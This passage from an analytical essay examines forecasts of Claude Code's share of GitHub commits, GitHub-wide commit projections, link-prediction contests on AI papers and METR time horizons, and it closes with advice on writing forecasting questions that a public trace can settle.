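24 × ln 2 ÷ ln(4.5 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 9 weeks

If the share kept doubling at that rate, it would be

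share after *t* weeks = 4.5% × 2^(*t*/9)

This gives about 12% by 11 June and more than 100% by the end of December, which is impossible. The usual remedy is an S-curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. On an S-curve with ceiling *K*, share ÷ (*K* − share) grows exponentially. With a ceiling of 100%, the forecast for the end of December drops to about 55%.

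But there is no good reason to set the ceiling at 100%, because other agents and people who write their own code will always make some of the commits. These are the forecasts for different ceilings:

| Assumption | 11 June 2026 | Week of 28 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 12% | Over 100% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 11% | 55% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 25% | 10% | 22% |
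| S-curve with a ceiling of 5% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

All four curves pass through the same two readings, yet by December they range from 5% to over 100%. More readings from the autumn and winter would have helped only a little, because the curves with high ceilings are nearly identical until the share gets well above 5%. So the forecaster has to choose the ceiling, and that choice largely determines the forecast. A ceiling of 25% would give roughly SemiAnalysis's "20%+".

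Another tracker measured the share at 4.79% on 11 June, close to the lowest curve and less than half of what the other curves predict. Part of the gap could come from measurement, since the two trackers may use different marks and different totals. On the first tracker's trend, for example, Claude Code would have had about 3% of commits on the day that SemiAnalysis reported 4%. But the measurement difference would have to be much larger, a factor of about 2.5, for a true share of 12% to appear as 4.79%.

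### The latest reading

Amplifying publishes weekly counts of Claude Code's marked commits but not their share of all public commits. The counts have been erratic:

| Week | Marked commits | Marked pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 2.5 million | 514,000 |
| Late October 2026 | 11.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Late November 2026 | 3.8 million | 1.9 million |

The August, October and November figures come from successive versions of the same index. Between October and November, marked commits fell by two-thirds while marked pull requests rose. That drop is well beyond the 30 to 40% swings that Amplifying warns about. Such a large drop within about a month looks more like a change in what the tracker's searches returned than a result of developers squashing more of their commits.

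To estimate Claude Code's share of public commits, we also need the total. Public repositories received about 57.8 million commits a week in March. Commits across all of GitHub, including private repositories, then rose about fivefold between April and September. If public commits grew just as fast, they reached about 305 million a week, and Claude Code's 3.8 million in late November were about 1% of them. If public commits had not grown since March, the share would be just under 7%.

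The October count, the tracker's highest, is less than 4% of 305 million. Dividing it by the March total, which was seven months out of date, gives 20%, and a careless reader could have concluded that the forecast had come true two months early.

In late November, 3.8 million commits would be 20% of the total only if public repositories received 19 million commits a week, a third of the March figure. The forecast will therefore almost certainly miss if it refers to marked public commits, but it looks much better if it refers to pull requests. Claude Code's mark was on 17.5% of the public pull requests that people and agents created on 30 November. In a separate Amplifying count for October, covering 32 programming languages, 30.1% of pull requests carried an agent mark. Claude Code accounted for 72.5% to 90.2% of those, depending on the language, which implies that it was already above 20%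 of all pull requests in that count.

### Why the share stopped rising

The share seems to have stalled both because Claude Code commits stopped growing and because total commits rose. Claude Code accounted for about 2.6 million commits a week in March (4.5% of 57.8 million), and Amplifying counted 2.5 million in August. Over roughly the same period, GitHub's monthly total doubled from 1.4 billion commits to 2.9 billion. Marked Claude Code commits would have had to grow about elevenfold for their share to keep doubling every nine weeks while the total doubled.

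The number of marked commits may have stayed flat while total Claude Code commits rose, because users can switch the marks off and squashing a pull request can remove them. The developers most eager to use a coding agent had also probably adopted one by March, which would slow growth regardless of the marks.

Codex doesn't sign its commits, so they count toward GitHub's total but not toward any agent's share. If unmarked agents grow faster than Claude Code, Claude Code's share can fall even while the amount of AI-written code is rising quickly. The forecast could then fail even though SemiAnalysis was right that agents were taking over much of programming.

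The forecast's wording makes it harder to judge. O'Laughlin and colleagues gave the 4% as a share of "GitHub public commits" but the 20% as a share of "all daily commits". They probably meant the same thing both times, but read literally, the 20% forecast also covers private repositories, where only GitHub could check it.

### Daigle's 14 billion

GitHub's Kyle Daigle made a projection that went wrong in the opposite direction. In early April 2026, in a post that Willison reproduced, he put activity at 275 million commits a week. He described this as on pace for 14 billion in the year "if growth remains linear", and added that it wouldn't. The 14 billion figure is 52 weeks at 275 million each, so it assumes that the weekly volume stops growing.

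The projection covers the whole site, so it needs to be checked against other whole-site figures. HardverFokusz.hu's *Hatalmasat nőtt a GitHub az AI-forradalom miatt* (2026) gives three: 1.4 billion commits in April, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. These add up to 11.7 billion, so another 2.3 billion across the other six months up to September would have been enough to reach Daigle's total for the year. Two months at the pace he gave in April would have produced that many.

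September's figure may reflect a change of definition, so it is worth calculating the year's total without it as well:

| Months of 2026 | Billions of commits, with September at August's level | Billions of commits, with September as reported |
|---|---|---|
| January–March, at the early April pace | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| April | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| May–July, at April's level | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| August | 2.9 | 2.9 |
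| September | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| October–December, at September's level | 8.7 | 22.2 |
| **Total** | **23.7** | **41.7** |

Even the cautious version is 70% above the projection, and the other is three times as high. EconoTimes reported 17.9 billion pushes for the year to 30 September, which also suggests that commits exceeded the projection, since a push normally contains at least one commit.

The projection underestimated activity in 2026, but the fourteenfold growth that people inferred from it was far too high, because Daigle's figure of 1 billion commits for 2025 was almost certainly a different kind of count. Hüber's article *GitHub*, on the German site ComputerBase, reports that September's 7.4 billion was only five times the figure a year earlier.

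The errors in the two forecasts are connected. Commits across GitHub grew much faster than Daigle's arithmetic implied, and that growth made it harder for any one agent to increase its share. A forecast of an agent's share therefore depends on an assumption about total commits, even if that assumption is unstated.

### Predicting what AI researchers will study

Researchers have tested forecasting more systematically with papers, because they can hide recent ones from a program and check its predictions against them. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2023) describe one such test, the Science4Cast contest, in *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction in an exponentially growing knowledge network*.

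One forecasting contest used a network of about 64,000 concepts extracted from the titles and abstracts of about 143,000 AI papers on arXiv. Two concepts were linked if they had appeared together in the same title or abstract. For instance, "graph neural network" and "protein design" would be unlinked until a paper combined them. Contestants received the network as of 2017 and had to predict which unlinked pairs would be linked by 2020.

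The winning entry had an AUC of about 0.93, so it usually scored a pair that later became linked above one that didn't. It combined decision trees with a neural network that took account of when each link had formed. The best methods in the contest relied on features chosen by hand, such as how many links each concept had, how fast it was gaining them, and how many neighbours the two concepts shared. They did better than methods that left a neural network to find the useful patterns itself.

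The base-rate problem arises here too, because most pairs of concepts never become linked. Suppose 1% of a million unlinked pairs will be linked within three years. A method that finds half of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would have an AUC of roughly that size. It would flag 5,000 pairs correctly and 19,800 wrongly, so about four out of five predictions would be false. The flagged pairs would still be 20 times as likely to become linked as a random pair, which might be good enough for a researcher looking for ideas, but anyone deciding which research to fund would need a more accurate list.

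Science4Cast is a fair test because the prediction and the outcome come from the same kind of record under the same rule. For the same reason, it only forecasts what people will write about, since a paper can link two concepts whether or not its idea works. A method limited to a fixed list of concepts also can't predict an idea that nobody has named yet. The contest ended before ChatGPT was released. If AI now helps people write many more papers, links could multiply faster than new ideas, and a program trained on the older network would underestimate how quickly links form.

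### What forecasters of advanced AI rely on

Forecasts of when AI will match the best human researchers are about capability, and two of the most prominent recent pieces of evidence rely little on public traces.

METR (2026) gives direct test results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks on which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. METR reported in November that time horizons on its tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

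An increase from one hour to 27 over 20 months is nearly five doublings, or one every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than METR's figure of 3.6. The difference could reflect faster progress or the change of tasks. Direct tests therefore have some of the same trouble with changing definitions as traces do, but METR chooses its tasks and can run an old model on the new ones, while a researcher who counts commits can't add signatures that developers left off in 2024.

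Commits couldn't replace these tests. The time horizon depends on how long the work would have taken a person and how many times the agent failed first, and a commit doesn't show either.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* the same month. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company. It would be hard to get such an estimate from public commits, because AI companies do most of this work in private.

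Even SemiAnalysis relied on evidence other than commit counts when it argued that agents would spread from programming to other office work. O'Laughlin and colleagues cited METR's time horizons, which they said were doubling every four to seven months. They also cited a developer survey in which 84% of programmers used AI but only 31% used agents, and a statement by Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, that Claude Code wrote "pretty much 100%" of his team's code.

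Evidence from inside a company is closer to what forecasters want to know, but it isn't easy to interpret. The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it twice as fast. The same research then takes 80% as long, so it speeds up by a factor of only 1.25. Even if coding took no time, the factor would be 1.67. People also misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's earlier trial did. Outsiders can recount public commits but usually can't check a company's figures.

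Traces can show how fast a tool is spreading outside the companies that make it, which is useful for forecasting AI's effects on jobs or on the software industry. They are a poor substitute for tests when forecasting what the best systems will be able to do. For example, the sixfold rise in GitHub's commit total mostly shows that agents commit often, so it gives forecasters little reason to raise the odds of very advanced AI in 2027.

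### Writing a question that a trace can settle

Forecasting contests and prediction markets need questions with a clear answer, which public counts may not provide unless the question specifies what is counted and when. "Will Claude Code reach 20% on GitHub in 2026?" could resolve as a clear no based on its share of commits, a near miss based on its share of pull requests on one day in November, or a yes based on its share of October's pull requests in 32 languages.

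Even naming the source may not be enough to settle a forecast. In the December edition of Amplifying's index, a table lists 286,000 marked pull requests for OpenAI's Codex in the latest week, but the text beside it, which seems to be left over from an earlier edition, describes a plateau of 135,000 to 155,000. A forecast that Codex would pass 200,000 could be judged right or wrong from the same page.

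A fair question needs a fixed definition, a stable counting rule and a named source. For example:

> Will at least 20% of non-merge commits that reached public GitHub repositories between 7 and 20 December 2026 carry a Claude Code co-author line, according to the table tracker X publishes on 4 January 2027?

The definition specifies the unit, the repositories and the mark. Asking about two weeks instead of one day reduces the effect of a bad reading, though it wouldn't have helped with errors as large as the swing between October and November. The question should also include the exact search pattern, so that the tracker's owner can't change the answer by adding a new pattern. It also needs a backup source, or a rule for cancelling it, in case the tracker closes or changes its method. Saving a copy of the table on the chosen date prevents later revisions from reopening the question.

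The rule also has to stay stable on the platform's side, which the person asking the question can't guarantee. If Anthropic turned the co-author line off by default on 10 December, the share would collapse within days. The question would still have a clear answer, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how much people use Claude Code. A question about diffusion therefore needs at least one more measure, such as a survey with constant wording, to check whether the trace still reflects use.

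Betting money on a trace also gives people a reason to fake it. Anyone can add a Claude Code co-author line to a commit, and a script can make thousands of commits. With 305 million public commits a week, raising Claude Code's share by one percentage point would take about 3 million extra marked commits a week, which would be hard to hide from GitHub. In a question about fifteen projects with 17,000 commits between them, the same increase would take fewer than 200 extra commits, although the projects' maintainers would have to accept them.
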